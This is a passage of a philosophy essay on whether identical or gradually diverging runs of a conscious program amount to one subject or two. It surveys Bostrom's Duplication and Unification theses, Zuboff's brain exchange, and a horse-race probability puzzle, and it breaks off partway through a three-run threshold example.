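# When a changing computation gives rise to a second conscious subject: sharp thresholds and gradual divergence

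## What is being counted, and three ways a computation can change

The individuation of conscious computations is the problem of how many subjects of experience exist when one or more computers run a program that gives rise to a mind. It belongs to the philosophy of mind, alongside older puzzles about divided brains and people who split in two. Programs make the problem harder to avoid, because anyone can copy a program exactly.

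Suppose two computers run the same program, which simulates a person sitting in a room and looking at an unlit lamp. Both simulations start from the same state and receive the same inputs, so they match in every detail for an hour. Then the lamp turns red in one simulation and green in the other. A minute later one simulated person is thinking about red and the other about green, and it is hard to deny that there are two subjects. When did the second subject come into existence? There may have been two subjects since the second computer started. The second may have appeared when the lamps came on, or some steps later, once the colours had made enough difference to what followed. Or the number may have gone from one to two without any moment at which it changed. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes a similar case, in which someone stops, copies and restarts a sentient program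 so that one successor sees red and the other green, and asks whether two copies of one program bring "twice as much experience, or only the same experience".

Anyone forecasting the number of digital minds faces the same question. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists cloning and forking (copying a running system so that the copies then develop separately) among the obstacles to counting distinct individuals. Tying each individual to a piece of hardware doesn't solve the problem, since one machine can run several models. Counting basic operations avoids the question of identity, but forecasters then have to decide what the totals mean.

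### Conscious subjects

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences joined by phenomenal unity, the relation between experiences that someone has together as parts of one overall experience. In their example, a man named Marcel sips tea with cake crumbs in it and remembers his days in Combray. The warmth, the taste and the memory belong to one field of consciousness, and there is something it is like to have them together. If a woman elsewhere is listening to a piano sonata at the same moment, her experience is not part of that field.

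Philosophers disagree about what unity consists in. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers explain it from the top down, holding that experiences are unified because they are parts of a single more complex experience. Barry Dainton explains it from the bottom up, through a relation of co-consciousness that links one experience to another and can't be analyzed further. Schwitzgebel and Nelson take no side, and their definition works with either view. If experiences A, B and C are each unified with the other two and with nothing else, one subject has all three together. If D is unified with no other experience, another subject has only D.

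A subject in this narrow sense is different from a person, a body or a cognitive system, and one body could in principle hold two subjects that cooperate well enough to pass for a single person. Schwitzgebel and Nelson choose this notion partly because it is the hardest test for their thesis that the number of subjects need not always be a definite whole number. An indefinite count is most counterintuitive when applied to consciousness itself. The thesis is easier to defend on broader definitions, because bodies can overlap, as those of some conjoined twins do, and persons who last through time can merge, split or slowly change in the cases that Derek Parfit discussed in the 1980s.

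When a computation is copied, the narrow notion also lets us separate the number of experiences from the question of personal identity. Bostrom (2006) makes the same distinction in *Quantity of experience*. He points out that one could hold that a single person has two indistinguishable experiences at once, or that two persons literally share one experience.

However, the definition describes a subject only at a given time. Marcel does not have his experiences at noon together with those he has an hour later, so the definition alone does not determine whether they belong to one lasting subject. Anyone who claims that a subject survives, ends or gives way to another needs a further relation that holds across time, such as memory or causal continuity.

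### Programs, runs and what depends on them

A program is a set of instructions, and any number of machines can follow it. A run is one physical execution of a program, with its own sequence of states. The two simulated people in the lamp case are two runs of the same program.

Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, describe such a run simply. A computer's memory represents the current state of a simulated brain in terms of atoms, neurons or thoughts. A program repeatedly computes the next state from the current one and from inputs that stand for sensory information. If the simulated time between states is short enough, these separate steps can accurately model a continuous process.

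In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers's central requirement for implementing a computation is that the causal relations among a machine's physical states mirror the formal relations among the computation's states. If the program goes from state 5 to state 6, the physical condition that stands for 5 must cause the one that stands for 6. It is not enough for the machine to pass through patterns that an observer could label as the right states. Schneider and Olum doubt that causation sharply separates implementing a computation from merely passing through its states. They imagine a computer that copies each state from another machine, then calculates the same state and writes it over the copy, and they see no clear reason why the second step should turn a mere copier into a thinker. The cases of drift, separation and alteration below avoid this dispute,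 because every machine in them computes its own states.

Philosophers describe the dependence of minds on physical systems as supervenience. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", in the slogan from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience*. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example of two tables, which cannot differ in solidity without differing in atomic structure. If experience supervenes on the physical in this way, two computers in the same physical condition cannot have different kinds of experience. But supervenience is only a constraint, and Bennett stresses that it leaves open what explains the constraint.

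Supervenience also leaves open how many experiences there are. Things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a forger who reproduces an El Greco down to the last microphysical detail. The copy and the original are qualitatively identical in their physical make-up, but they are two canvases. Two matching computers are likewise two machines. They might produce two experiences that are exactly alike, or one experience with two physical bases. Bostrom calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification.

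All of this assumes that some computations are conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median participant gave a 90% probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. Reasons for doubt included theories on which experience needs a biological basis, and the chance that a theory not yet conceived rules out digital minds. Bostrom goes slightly further than possibility. He supposes that a sufficiently powerful digital computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences, though he does not claim that this is a necessary truth. He supposes this partly for convenience, since he says his cases could be restated with brains in vats. Most of the puzzles therefore remain even for someone who thinks silicon can never be conscious.

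### Drift, separation and alteration

A computation can change in several ways that might bring a second subject into being, and discussions often run them together.

Drift is a growing difference in content between two runs that began identical. In the lamp case, for example, both computers exist from the start and their construction doesn't change, but the states they pass through come to differ. Drift can also begin without any new input. Schneider and Olum consider 100 identical simulations, several of which deviate because their computers malfunction.

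Separation is the loss of the causal links that made two halves of a machine work as one. Bostrom's example is a computer built of copper wire. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise into a wire, so that current flows along both halves but cannot cross between them, and then does the same to every other component. The result is two computers that can be moved to different cities. Both halves carry the same signals throughout. Yudkowsky mentions an imaginary biological counterpart, the Ebborians, whose brains are flat sheets that can split into two thinner sheets.

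In alteration, a single run changes over time. Suppose that every night an engineer changes one stored memory or habit in a simulated violinist, and that after thirty years the program simulates an accountant who has never held a violin. There was never more than one run. If there were two subjects, they existed one after the other, so the question is whether a second subject replaced the first and, if so, when.

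A single case can combine these changes. An Ebborian whose brain divides, and whose halves then look in different directions, has gone through separation followed by drift. But an argument about one kind of change may not apply to another. Even if a small difference in content can never create a subject, cutting the last wire between two halves of a machine might.

### Sharp and gradual accounts

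A threshold account is any view on which the number of subjects changes at an exact point in a gradual series of changes, whether or not anyone could find that point. A gradual account is any view on which the number changes without such a point.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson observe that a gradual series leaves four options: the number of subjects stays the same throughout, there are no subjects at any stage, the number jumps, or it changes gradually. They set aside the first option as one for radical panpsychists, who think every collection of particles is conscious, and the second as one for radical eliminativists, who think nothing is. That is reasonable for the cases they have in mind, such as two brains that a surgeon joins one neural connection at a time, but it would not be for drift. Anyone who accepts Duplication can say, without holding either radical view, that the lamp case contained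 two subjects from the beginning.

Gradual accounts come in two forms. In the first, the number of subjects in the middle of the series is indeterminate, meaning that no whole number is definitely the right count, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. In the second, the number is intermediate, meaning that it is definite but lies between whole numbers, as in Bostrom's example of a system that produces 0.85 of a stream of experience. Readers can't tell from a decimal alone which view its user holds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that someone could write 0.9 to record that an indeterminate case is close to definitely being one subject, without claiming that nine tenths of a subject exists.

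The main argument for gradual accounts is the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually attributed to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and after enough steps, a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives three conditions for an argument of this kind: an ordered series of cases, little or no noticeable difference between neighbours, and a word that clearly applies at one end but not at the other. The best-known replies match the accounts just described. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is, so one of the steps is false even though it looks plausible. Most other theorists hold that for some cases in the middle, there is no fact about whether the word applies.

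Both families of accounts have a symmetry problem. When two runs start alike and gradually diverge, nothing seems to identify either one as the new subject. The accounts must also explain what happens to the original subject in fission, where one subject has two later successors with equal claims to be it.

### A run as 1,000 bits

A small model makes the rival views easier to compare. Let the state of a run be a string of 1,000 bits, each 0 or 1. If *x*ₙ is the state at step *n* and *i*ₙ the input, the program is a function *f* that gives the next state:

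*x*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₙ, *i*ₙ)

The distance *d* between two runs is the number of bits on which their current states differ, from 0 to 1,000. Two deterministic runs that begin in the same state and receive the same inputs stay at distance 0. If one bit records the colour of the lamp, then *d* = 1 just after the lamps come on. Later steps may spread the difference to thoughts and memories, raising *d* to 12, then 90, then 300.

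Any two states at distance *d* are connected by a chain of *d* single-bit changes, which provides the series for the sorites argument. Suppose there is one subject at distance 0, as Unification implies, and there are plainly two at distance 500. If every distance in between has a definite count of either one or two, then there must be a smallest distance at which the count is two, and that distance is a threshold. A gradual account therefore has to deny that every distance has such a count. One form says that some distances have no definite count, and the other says that some have a count such as 1.4. Supervaluationists, who call a vague statement true when it is true on every way of making its words precise, accept that there is a smallest distance at which the count is two, but deny of each particular distance that it is definitely the one. Their view still belongs with the gradual accounts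 because they name no exact point.

The chain is a series of possible cases, and an actual pair of runs may skip most of them. A program can turn a difference of one bit into a difference of fifty in a single step. The second subject would then begin at the same moment whether the threshold is 30 bits or 40, even though the choice of threshold affects which pairs of runs count as two subjects.

The scale also needs some care at its upper end. If every bit in two states came from the toss of a fair coin, the states would differ on about 500 bits, so unrelated runs should sit near the middle of the range. A distance of 1,000 means that each bit in one state is the reverse of its counterpart, which is an extremely orderly relation. Nor are all bits alike: some may record the colour of a lamp, while others hold details that never enter the simulated person's consciousness. The distance therefore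 measures difference between states of a machine, which is at best a rough guide to difference in experience. (A real mind would presumably need far more than 1,000 bits; the small number keeps the arithmetic short.)

The model fits drift directly. It also fits alteration if *d* is the distance between a run's present state and the state it would have had if nobody had interfered. It doesn't fit separation, because the two halves of Bostrom's computer stay at distance 0 from the first strip of insulation to the last, and only the number and strength of the links between them change. The model also can't give the starting count for drift, when the distance is 0. That count is one if Unification is true and two if Duplication is true.

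## Whether identical computations share one experience

The number of subjects in the lamp case before the lamps come on depends on whether Duplication or Unification is true. Bostrom considers two brains that are identical down to the last molecule, each of which would produce an experience if the other did not exist. If Duplication is true, the two brains produce two numerically distinct streams of experience, whereas if Unification is true, they produce only one. The same question arises for two deterministic computers running the same mind program in lockstep.

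Both theses concern experiences, not persons, so an argument that only one person is present does not by itself establish Unification.

Bostrom argues that the choice between the two theses matters because they have different consequences for what people ought to do and what they can learn. A strict physicalist might call the choice a matter of words, since everyone agrees on the physical facts about the two brains. Bostrom answers that no verbal convention could settle whether it is wrong to copy a brain in agony. Three of his four arguments for Duplication start from consequences of these kinds, and the other appeals directly to intuitions about what a brain's experience could depend on.

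### Pain and the infinite universe

Suppose someone can make an exact copy of a brain in severe pain. According to Unification, the copy adds no painful experience to the world, because the only experience it could produce already exists. There is then no hedonistic reason not to make the copy. But there seems to be a strong reason not to make it, so Unification looks false. Bostrom extends the argument to torture. If a torture victim's brain ended up in a state that already existed somewhere else, Unification would imply that the torturer had caused no additional pain.

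Not everyone accepts that copying makes things worse. One commenter on Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009) regards two synchronized copies under torture as one individual in two places, and sees no extra harm except the risk that they will diverge. The number of experiences also may not determine their value. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that someone could count repeated lives as distinct and still think the repetitions worthless. Conversely, a defender of Unification could say that one pain is worse when two brains sustain it. Bostrom's argument therefore also needs the premise that copying the brain could be bad only by adding painful experiences.

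His next argument uses cosmology:

1. The universe is infinite and contains infinitely many galaxies and planets.
2. Many local random processes have some chance of producing a human brain in any possible state.
3. With probability one, every possible human brain state therefore exists somewhere, whatever anyone does.
4. On Unification, another brain in one of those states adds no experience.
5. On Unification, then, nobody can cause a pain, a pleasure or any other human experience.
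6. People can cause experiences, so Unification is false.

Bostrom wrote in 2006 that the data suggested a flat or open universe, which is infinite if space has the simplest topology. He also wrote that it would be unacceptable to conclude that, if all possible suffering existed whatever anyone did, no one could have a reason to prevent suffering.

In *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a message to the Everything List email group, Marchal (2008) called this passage "not an argument, but wishful thinking". He accepts Duplication, so he objects only to the reasoning for it. He thinks ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. Preventing a torture would not abolish that kind of experience, but it might make the histories that contain it less common.

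A defender of Unification can add that an infinite universe is awkward for Duplication too. If infinitely many brains are already in the same painful state, adding another leaves the total amount of pain infinite. Duplication still has an advantage, because on that view a torturer can cause a particular pain that would not otherwise have existed, even if the total can't rise.

Exact duplicates could be common enough to matter, even though random activity at the synapses would soon make two matching brains differ. In an infinite universe, every state a brain passes through would have a match somewhere by chance. Deterministic computers with identical inputs also remain in matching states for as long as the hardware works.

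### Two temperature readings

Bostrom's third argument concerns evidence. Physicists measure the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left from the early universe, at about 2.7 K. In a universe large enough to contain every possible human experience, some observers see a reading of 3.1 K even if the true temperature is 2.7 K, because their instruments or senses have misled them. Although every reading occurs somewhere, Bostrom argues that our own is still evidence of the true temperature because misled observers are rare. We should reason as though we were typical, and a typical observer is very unlikely to be misled.

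Some simple numbers show how the answer depends on Duplication. Suppose that the temperature is either 2.7 K or 3.1 K, that these are the only readings, and that a fraction *e* of observers get the wrong one. An observation of 2.7 K then favours the hypothesis that the temperature is 2.7 K by a ratio of

(1 − *e*) / *e*

If one observer in a million is wrong, the ratio of right to wrong observers is 999,999 to 1. This calculation counts every observer separately, including those with identical experiences.

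On Unification, each fully specific experience exists only once. Suppose there are *k* such ways to experience a reading of 2.7 K and another *k* ways to experience 3.1 K. All of them occur whatever the temperature is, so the share that involve 2.7 K is *k*/2*k*, or one half, on both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the reading is no evidence for either hypothesis. Bostrom notes that unequal numbers would not help. If there were three times as many ways to experience 2.7 K, the share would be three quarters on both hypotheses.

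Schneider and Olum give a similar example from the search for the Higgs boson. A five-sigma result means that such data had less than one chance in a million of occurring if the particle did not exist. In a universe with many millions of copies of the CERN physicists, some teams would get such data even if it did not exist. Our physicists can be confident that the Higgs exists only if they may assume that they are not one of those teams.

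A defender of Unification might respond by giving experiences different weights. The experience of reading 2.7 K would be one experience with a large weight, because so many brains realize it, and this would restore the ratio of 999,999 to 1. Marchal similarly attaches weight to whole histories of computation instead of momentary states, although he thinks Duplication follows. However, what we should believe would then depend on the number of physical copies, and presumably so would how much we should care about a pain, so it is hard to see what difference it makes that the experience is "really" one. Bostrom allows that defenders of Unification might find some such escape, but thinks it would be less natural than accepting Duplication. The argument from evidence is harder to resist than the one from pain, because it doesn't depend on any view about the value of copies.

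### Dependence on distant duplicates

Bostrom also objects that, under Unification, whether your brain produces experience depends on what has happened in other brains. He imagines that at 10:32 pm your brain enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and starts to produce experience. At 10:34 pm it enters a sequence of states that another brain has already gone through, and stops producing experience. The other brain might be in a galaxy with no causal connection to ours, or might have existed millions of years ago. Whether you create a pain when you prick your finger would also depend on whether another brain had already gone through the same states.

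This description fits only one version of Unification, on which the first brain to reach a state produces the experience and later brains produce nothing. A defender can say instead that the experience occurs equally in every brain that realizes it. Your brain would then not stop producing experience at 10:34 pm. Whether it adds to the number of experiences in the world would still depend on a distant galaxy, but that is much less strange than your brain's experience stopping. It is no stranger than a bookshop's order for a novel adding to the number of titles in the town only if no shop there already stocks it.

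Kent sees no compelling reason to treat runs of the same life as one set of experiences when they happen in parallel on several computers, but as many when they happen in series on one computer. Restricting unification to simultaneous runs also seems harder to defend given relativity, because when two events are too far apart for light to travel from either to the other, there is no absolute fact about which came first. A view that unified only runs in that relation would imply that shared experiences split when one run entered the region that light from another could reach, and recombined if it moved back out. Unification is more consistent if it applies across all of space and time, so that a simulation running today would share its experience with an identical one that ran last year.

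### Zuboff's exchange of brain parts

In 2006 Bostrom could find only one explicit opinion on the question in the literature, that of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who favours Unification. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff asks you to imagine that a mad scientist has just removed your brain and put it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other end. Electrodes feed both brains the stimulation that yours would have received anyway, so it seems to you that nothing has happened. At this stage most of us would assume that there are two subjects, just as there can be two ashtrays of the same design.

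The scientist now exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other brain, so fast that the activity of both brains is unaffected. It doesn't seem that you, or even a quarter of you, moved to the far end of the table with that tissue. So you are wholly where you were. The scientist exchanges another quarter, and by the same reasoning you should still be wholly where you were. The same applies to the remaining quarters. In the end, all the tissue has moved to the opposite end of the table, but both subjects are where they started.

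But the scientist could have produced the same arrangement by swapping the brains' positions, and then we would say that the subjects had moved with them. The two procedures have indistinguishable results and differ only in their history. Zuboff finds it very implausible that history alone could determine which subject is on which side. He concludes that there was only one subject, whose single experience occurred in both brains from the start.

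Zuboff explains this conclusion by comparing an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* stocks one novel, and the novel contains one Huck. If you cut both books at the same page and swap their first halves, you disturb the identity of the copies but not of the novel. Zuboff suggests that the identity of an experience likewise depends on a pattern. The sense of being *this* experience, *here* and *mine*, is part of that pattern, so it is present in every copy.

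Bostrom replies that the exchange gives no reason to doubt Duplication. At every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, and an experience supervenes on each, so there are two streams throughout. That number is the same whether we say the brains traded places or stayed still and traded matter.

The reply seems right about the number of subjects. Zuboff's case shows that it is hard to say which earlier subject is identical to which later one, but ordinary objects raise a similar difficulty. If someone exchanged the two ashtrays quarter by quarter, nobody would infer that there had only ever been one. Zuboff would reject this parallel because he thinks there can be fractions of a brain but never of a subject or an experience. Much of his argument therefore depends on subjects being all-or-nothing, and people who accept an intermediate number of subjects have already given up something close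 to that premise.

Zuboff also has a statistical argument. If you find a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, and had no other reason to favour either hypothesis, you should think it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely that they are double-headed than that they are fair. He thinks your existence is similarly surprising on the ordinary view, which holds that you exist only because particular matter came together in a particular pattern, against enormous odds. Your existence would have been far more likely if any matter would have done, so he takes it as strong evidence that the particular matter is irrelevant to who you are.

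A critic can answer that different matter would have produced somebody else, who would have been just as surprised. Zuboff replies that this match of matter and pattern was special from your point of view before it came about. Zuboff and the critic therefore disagree about whether "I exist" is evidence of anything beyond the fact that someone does. Even if the statistical argument is sound, it supports a claim about persons. Zuboff argues that all conscious beings are one person, whatever they experience. Suppose one of the two brains registers a jab in the back while the other registers a familiar voice. On Zuboff's view, one person has both experiences but does not feel them together. The jab and the voice therefore belong to two conscious subjects in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's narrow sense, so Zuboff's theory of persons is compatible with drift producing a second subject.

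### Functional organization and the number of instances

Kent describes an argument for Unification that does not require tracking subjects through time. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then the system's physical make-up should not affect the experience, and the number of physical copies is part of that make-up. He adds that the difference between one copy and several is hard even to define, because we could regard a single computer as many computers running in parallel by imagining each wire divided.

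This argument does not justify its step from what an experience is like to how many experiences there are. A novel's text determines its plot without determining how many copies a publisher prints. Functional organization might likewise determine what an experience is like, while the number of experiences depends on the hardware. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, takes functionalism to have the opposite consequence. It lists Bostrom's split copper wire as a challenge because, if the right computation is enough for consciousness, dividing the computer should result in two identical experiences, which some people may find counterintuitive. Both Kent's reasoning and this objection need a principle for counting experiences, which functionalism alone does not supply.

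Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, adopt such a principle. They argue that if consciousness consists in computation, it must depend on the causal structure that a system really has, and not on an observer's way of labelling its states. If a conscious property *Q* depends only on this structure, then a brain *B* and a machine *M* that share the structure must share the property:

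*Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*)

The equation concerns what kind of experience there is and is compatible with both Duplication and Unification. Kanai and Ma address the number of experiences separately. They write that when two physically distinct systems realize the relevant organization, there are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person.

Kanai and Ma give little further argument for the comparison with brains, and it does not strongly support Duplication. Similar brains still differ in many details, so a defender of Unification also counts two experiences there. Zuboff could accept that the process has two instances, as he accepts that the novel has two copies, and still say that they are instances of one experience. But Kanai and Ma's emphasis on causal structure indirectly favours Duplication. If a system is conscious because of what its own parts do to one another,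 it would be odd for the number of experiences to depend on a machine that never interacts with that system.

### Whether extra copies add value

Wei Dai's post may contain the clearest case for the intuition that identical copies matter less. He imagines 100 identical simulations of our world that stay perfectly synchronized without communicating. The organization that runs them is nearly out of money. It can keep one simulation and shut down the other 99, or it can gamble, with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is 1 either way, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a utilitarian who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, and he guesses that most people would agree.

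Unification explains the preference because the certain option preserves the only experience there is, while the gamble probably ends it. Duplication can also explain it if extra copies have diminishing value. If *n* copies were worth √*n*, for example, the certain option would be worth 1 and the gamble 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. In the comments, Dai asks whether the preference comes from a partial belief in Unification or from an ethical view that two identical streams are not twice as valuable as one. Another reader suggests ordinary risk aversion, but that leaves Dai's question open, because people are averse to risking money mainly when the last hundred dollars are worth less to them than the first.

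There is another reason not to treat the preference as support for Unification. If copies of our world exist elsewhere in an infinite universe, then on Unification our experiences would continue even if every server lost power, so it would not matter which option the organization chose. Dai himself worries that the intuition implies we need not fear death as long as copies of us live on in other quantum branches or possible worlds, which hardly anyone finds intuitive.

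Near-copies are also a problem for Unification. Kent supposes that once or twice in a simulated life, a glitch slightly changes the shade of one pixel in the visual field. He thinks this should make almost no difference to the value of the life, or of many such lives together. MacAskill observes in *The Saturation View*, a discussion of the value of populations, that if Unification is true and only total wellbeing matters, an exact copy of a happy experience adds nothing, while a copy that differs just enough to count as another experience adds its full value. People who think a billion identical lives are hardly better than one usually think the same about a billion lives that differ by a pixel. Unification discounts only exact copies, so it explains their view poorly.

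### Machines that do every step twice

When a computer runs the same simulation of a person twice, it is unclear whether to count one observer or two. Schneider and Olum suppose that someone copies your brain into a simulation while you sleep. When you wake, they think, you should give even odds that you are the simulation, and with 100 simulations the odds should be 100 to 1 that you are one of them. They then describe a computer that carries out every process twice for reliability, as machines built by Tandem Computers did. If identical runs count separately, it seems that such a machine hosts two observers, and that you are twice as likely to be on it as on an ordinary one. Schneider and Olum find it odd that an engineer's choice about reliability could affect what a philosopher should believe about her own situation.

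It is also hard to limit which systems the doubling applies to. Every operation in an ordinary computer moves many electrons, so in a sense all computers are highly redundant, and brains are even more so. Schneider and Olum mention the idea that each human might count as many observers, but find it unattractive.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, raises the same problem when discussing a predictor that forecasts a person's choice by simulating their thoughts, perhaps several times. In a footnote, he asks people who count two observers what they think about redundant hardware, and people who count one what happens when the difference between the runs is barely perceptible.

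When circuits run in parallel, Bostrom counts an additional experience only if the added circuit is insulated from the original and large enough to have produced an experience on its own. Suppose an engineer doubles every logic gate in a computer, and the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. If one gate of a pair fails, the computer still performs the same computation, and neither set of gates could compute something different from the other. Only tiny fragments of the computation occur twice, and Bostrom thinks a single gate does far too little to produce an experience, so he would not count a second experience here.

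By this test, a machine that combines its results after every step has one subject, and so does a wire full of electrons. A machine that runs the whole program twice on insulated circuits, and compares the answers only at the end, has two. The engineer's choice still matters, because it determines whether there are two systems that could have had different thoughts. The test does not remove every problem, since an engineer could merge the circuits at any interval from ten steps to ten million, and somewhere in that range it becomes unclear whether there is a second subject. Schneider and Olum count identical runs separately anyway, because they think the alternative is worse. One of their reasons comes from a thought experiment about a horse race, in which a trivial change to some simulations alters each gambler's chance of having won.

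### Where the second subject can come from

The two theses disagree about when the second subject arises. In the 1,000-bit model, let *N*(*d*) be the number of subjects that two separate computers produce when their states differ on *d* bits. On Duplication, *N*(0) = 2, and the number stays 2 as *d* increases, so drift doesn't create a subject. When one lamp turns red and the other green, two subjects who already existed begin to have different experiences, and the original subject doesn't have to become anything else.

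When one computer is split into two halves whose states never differ, Duplication implies that the second subject must come from the loss of the links between them. Unification implies that the split creates no second subject as long as their states remain identical.

On Unification, *N*(0) = 1, and drift creates the second subject. This can also reverse. If both lamps went out and both simulated people lost every trace of the colours they had seen, the distance would return to 0 and the two subjects would become one, even though both computers were still running. Unification gives the count only for runs that match exactly, so it does not imply that a one-bit difference is enough for a second experience, or that the second experience begins at any exact number of bits.

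## A threshold of difference between two runs

If Unification is true, a threshold account of drift has to state how much two runs must differ before there is a second subject. Let *x* and *y* be the states of two runs, and let *e*(*x*) be the whole experience that a run in state *x* would produce if it were the only one. There are three obvious places to put the threshold:

- a physical threshold, with two subjects whenever *x* ≠ *y*
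- an experience threshold, with two subjects whenever *e*(*x*) ≠ *e*(*y*)
- a size threshold, with two subjects whenever *d*(*x*, *y*) > *k*, for some fixed number of bits *k*

If experience supervenes on the physical, two runs can't reach the experience threshold without also reaching the physical one, but they can reach the physical threshold alone, because some bits hold details that never enter the simulated person's consciousness. Bostrom does not choose between the two thresholds. He introduces Unification with an example of brains that match atom for atom, but in his argument about temperature readings he assumes that each fully specific experience exists only once, which fits the experience threshold better.

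### One bit, one atom

A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* was willing to say that two identical copies of a person are one person, but could not believe that flipping a single bit would suddenly make them two, and asked whether flipping it back would make them one again.

Another reader defended the physical threshold. Suppose the original resolves, before being copied, to become a Sufi if the bit is 0 and a Mennonite if it is 1, and the bit then records which copy each one is. Everyone will eventually agree that there are two people, and the reader thought the first difference was the only justifiable point at which to say the second one began. The reader saw no special problem with flipping the bit back, since adding 1 to 5 and then subtracting 1 gives 5 again.

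The arithmetic is a fair answer to the worry about reversal, because Unification already implies that two subjects become one if their runs match again. But the religious example works only because the copies eventually think about that bit. Until one of them recalls it, neither copy's experience depends on it. A third reader compared the change to stealing someone's books and returning them before the owner notices, and held that nothing significant happens until a copy reads the altered memory. The defender replied that secretly taking $100 from a bank account is theft even if the thief puts it back in time, and that merging the two copies might likewise be murder. But the account's owner did have less money for a while, whereas if the copies never had different experiences, it is hard to say who died or what anyone lost.

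Schneider and Olum raise the same difficulty with atoms. In their example, 100 simulations run on computers that malfunction, and the programs might come to differ in only one simulated atom. They call this a weak reason for a new observer to come to exist, since the change is indistinguishable, and they see no cutoff that isn't arbitrary. The physical threshold is open to the objection that nobody could notice the change, but the objection about arbitrariness does not really apply to it, since zero is a less arbitrary number than 10 or 37.

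A threshold must also specify which physical differences count. Two real computers never match atom for atom, even when every bit in their memories agrees. If differences between atoms count, Unification almost never applies to actual machines, and two computers running the same program produce two subjects. A defender will probably reply that only differences in the computation count, because only the computation affects what the simulated person experiences. But by the same reasoning, bits that don't affect experience shouldn't count either, and a defender who excludes them has adopted the experience threshold.

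### The horse race

Schneider and Olum use a horse race to turn the oddity about single atoms into an argument about probability. They imagine 1,000 simulations in 10 groups of 100. The simulations within each group are identical, but each group has bet on a different horse in a ten-horse race. Identical runs count once, so there are 10 observers, one of whom has bet on the winning horse. Each observer knows all this and should give herself a 1/10 chance of winning.

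After the race, the program makes a tiny change to each of the 100 simulations that bet on the winner, so that no two of them still match. The change affects nothing they are conscious of. On the physical threshold, there are now 100 winners, while each of the other nine groups still counts as one loser. That makes 109 observers, and each should think her chance of having won is 100/109, about 92%.

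| Stage | Chance of winning if identical runs count once | Chance of winning if every run counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the race | 1/10 | 100/1,000 = 1/10 |
| After the program alters the winners | 100/109 | 100/1,000 = 1/10 |
| If the program then reverses the changes | 1/10 | 100/1,000 = 1/10 |

Schneider and Olum note that the jump may come before anyone posts the result. The gambler has learned only that the race is over, which she always knew would happen, but her odds of winning have gone from 9 to 1 against to about 11 to 1 in favour. If the program had altered all the losers instead, there would have been 900 losers and one winner, and her chance of winning would have fallen to 1/901.

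Suppose a bookmaker now offers each simulation a ticket that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if her horse has won. At 92% this looks like a good buy. All 1,000 simulations buy one, paying $900 in total and collecting $100, so the bookmaker finishes $800 ahead. A defender of the physical threshold can reply that we should add up gains and losses by subject. The 100 winning subjects gain 10 cents each and the nine losing subjects lose 90 cents each, for a total gain of $1.90. So the bet does not prove that the gambler's reasoning is inconsistent, even though the bookmaker profits.

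One way to avoid the jump is to count all 109 observers from the start, because runs that will later differ were always separate. Schneider and Olum think this is worse, because it allows communication backward in time. Before the race, the ten groups are alike in every relevant respect, with 100 machines in each. The only reason one group would contain 100 observers and another only one is that the first group's horse is going to win. A gambler who reasons that she is probably in the group with 100 observers should therefore be 92% confident of winning as soon as she has placed her bet.

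Nobody outside the simulations could use this to pick the winner, because all ten groups would be equally confident whichever horse was going to win. But the number of observers at earlier times would still depend on what happened later. If the programmer cancelled the changes at the last moment, there would have been only ten observers all along. The proposal also abandons Unification for these runs, because it counts 100 simulations in exactly the same state as 100 observers. Schneider and Olum conclude that duplicates count separately in all circumstances.

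Their version of the race is not a problem for the experience threshold, because the changes never enter anyone's consciousness. But if each of the 100 winners sees a wall of a slightly different colour, there are 109 different experiences. *The Anthropic Trilemma* contains a similar case, in which someone splits into a trillion copies, each of which sees a scene that differs in some small detail, and all the copies then forget the detail and merge. If the threshold requires a difference of a certain size, larger changes to the scenery would meet it. The race is therefore a problem for any view on which differences multiply subjects, provided that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be any of the subjects.

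Duplication has a version of this problem too. In Yudkowsky's main example, a computer program with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery arranges for a trillion copies of itself to wake for ten seconds if it wins, and then to merge. If every copy counts, odds of a billion to one against become about a thousand to one in favour. Yudkowsky put the case to Bostrom, who suggested that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This is the same rise and fall as in the middle column of the table. On Duplication, the trick requires a trillion extra runs, while on the physical threshold it requires one altered atom in each of 100 machines that were already running.

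### Three runs and a limit of ten bits

A size threshold seems to answer the one-bit objection, because a stray atom makes too small a difference to cross it, while a change of religion makes a large enough one. Suppose two runs share a subject as long as they differ on no more than 10 bits. Run A's state is all zeros. Run B's has ones in the first six places, run C's has ones in the first twelve, and both have zeros elsewhere.

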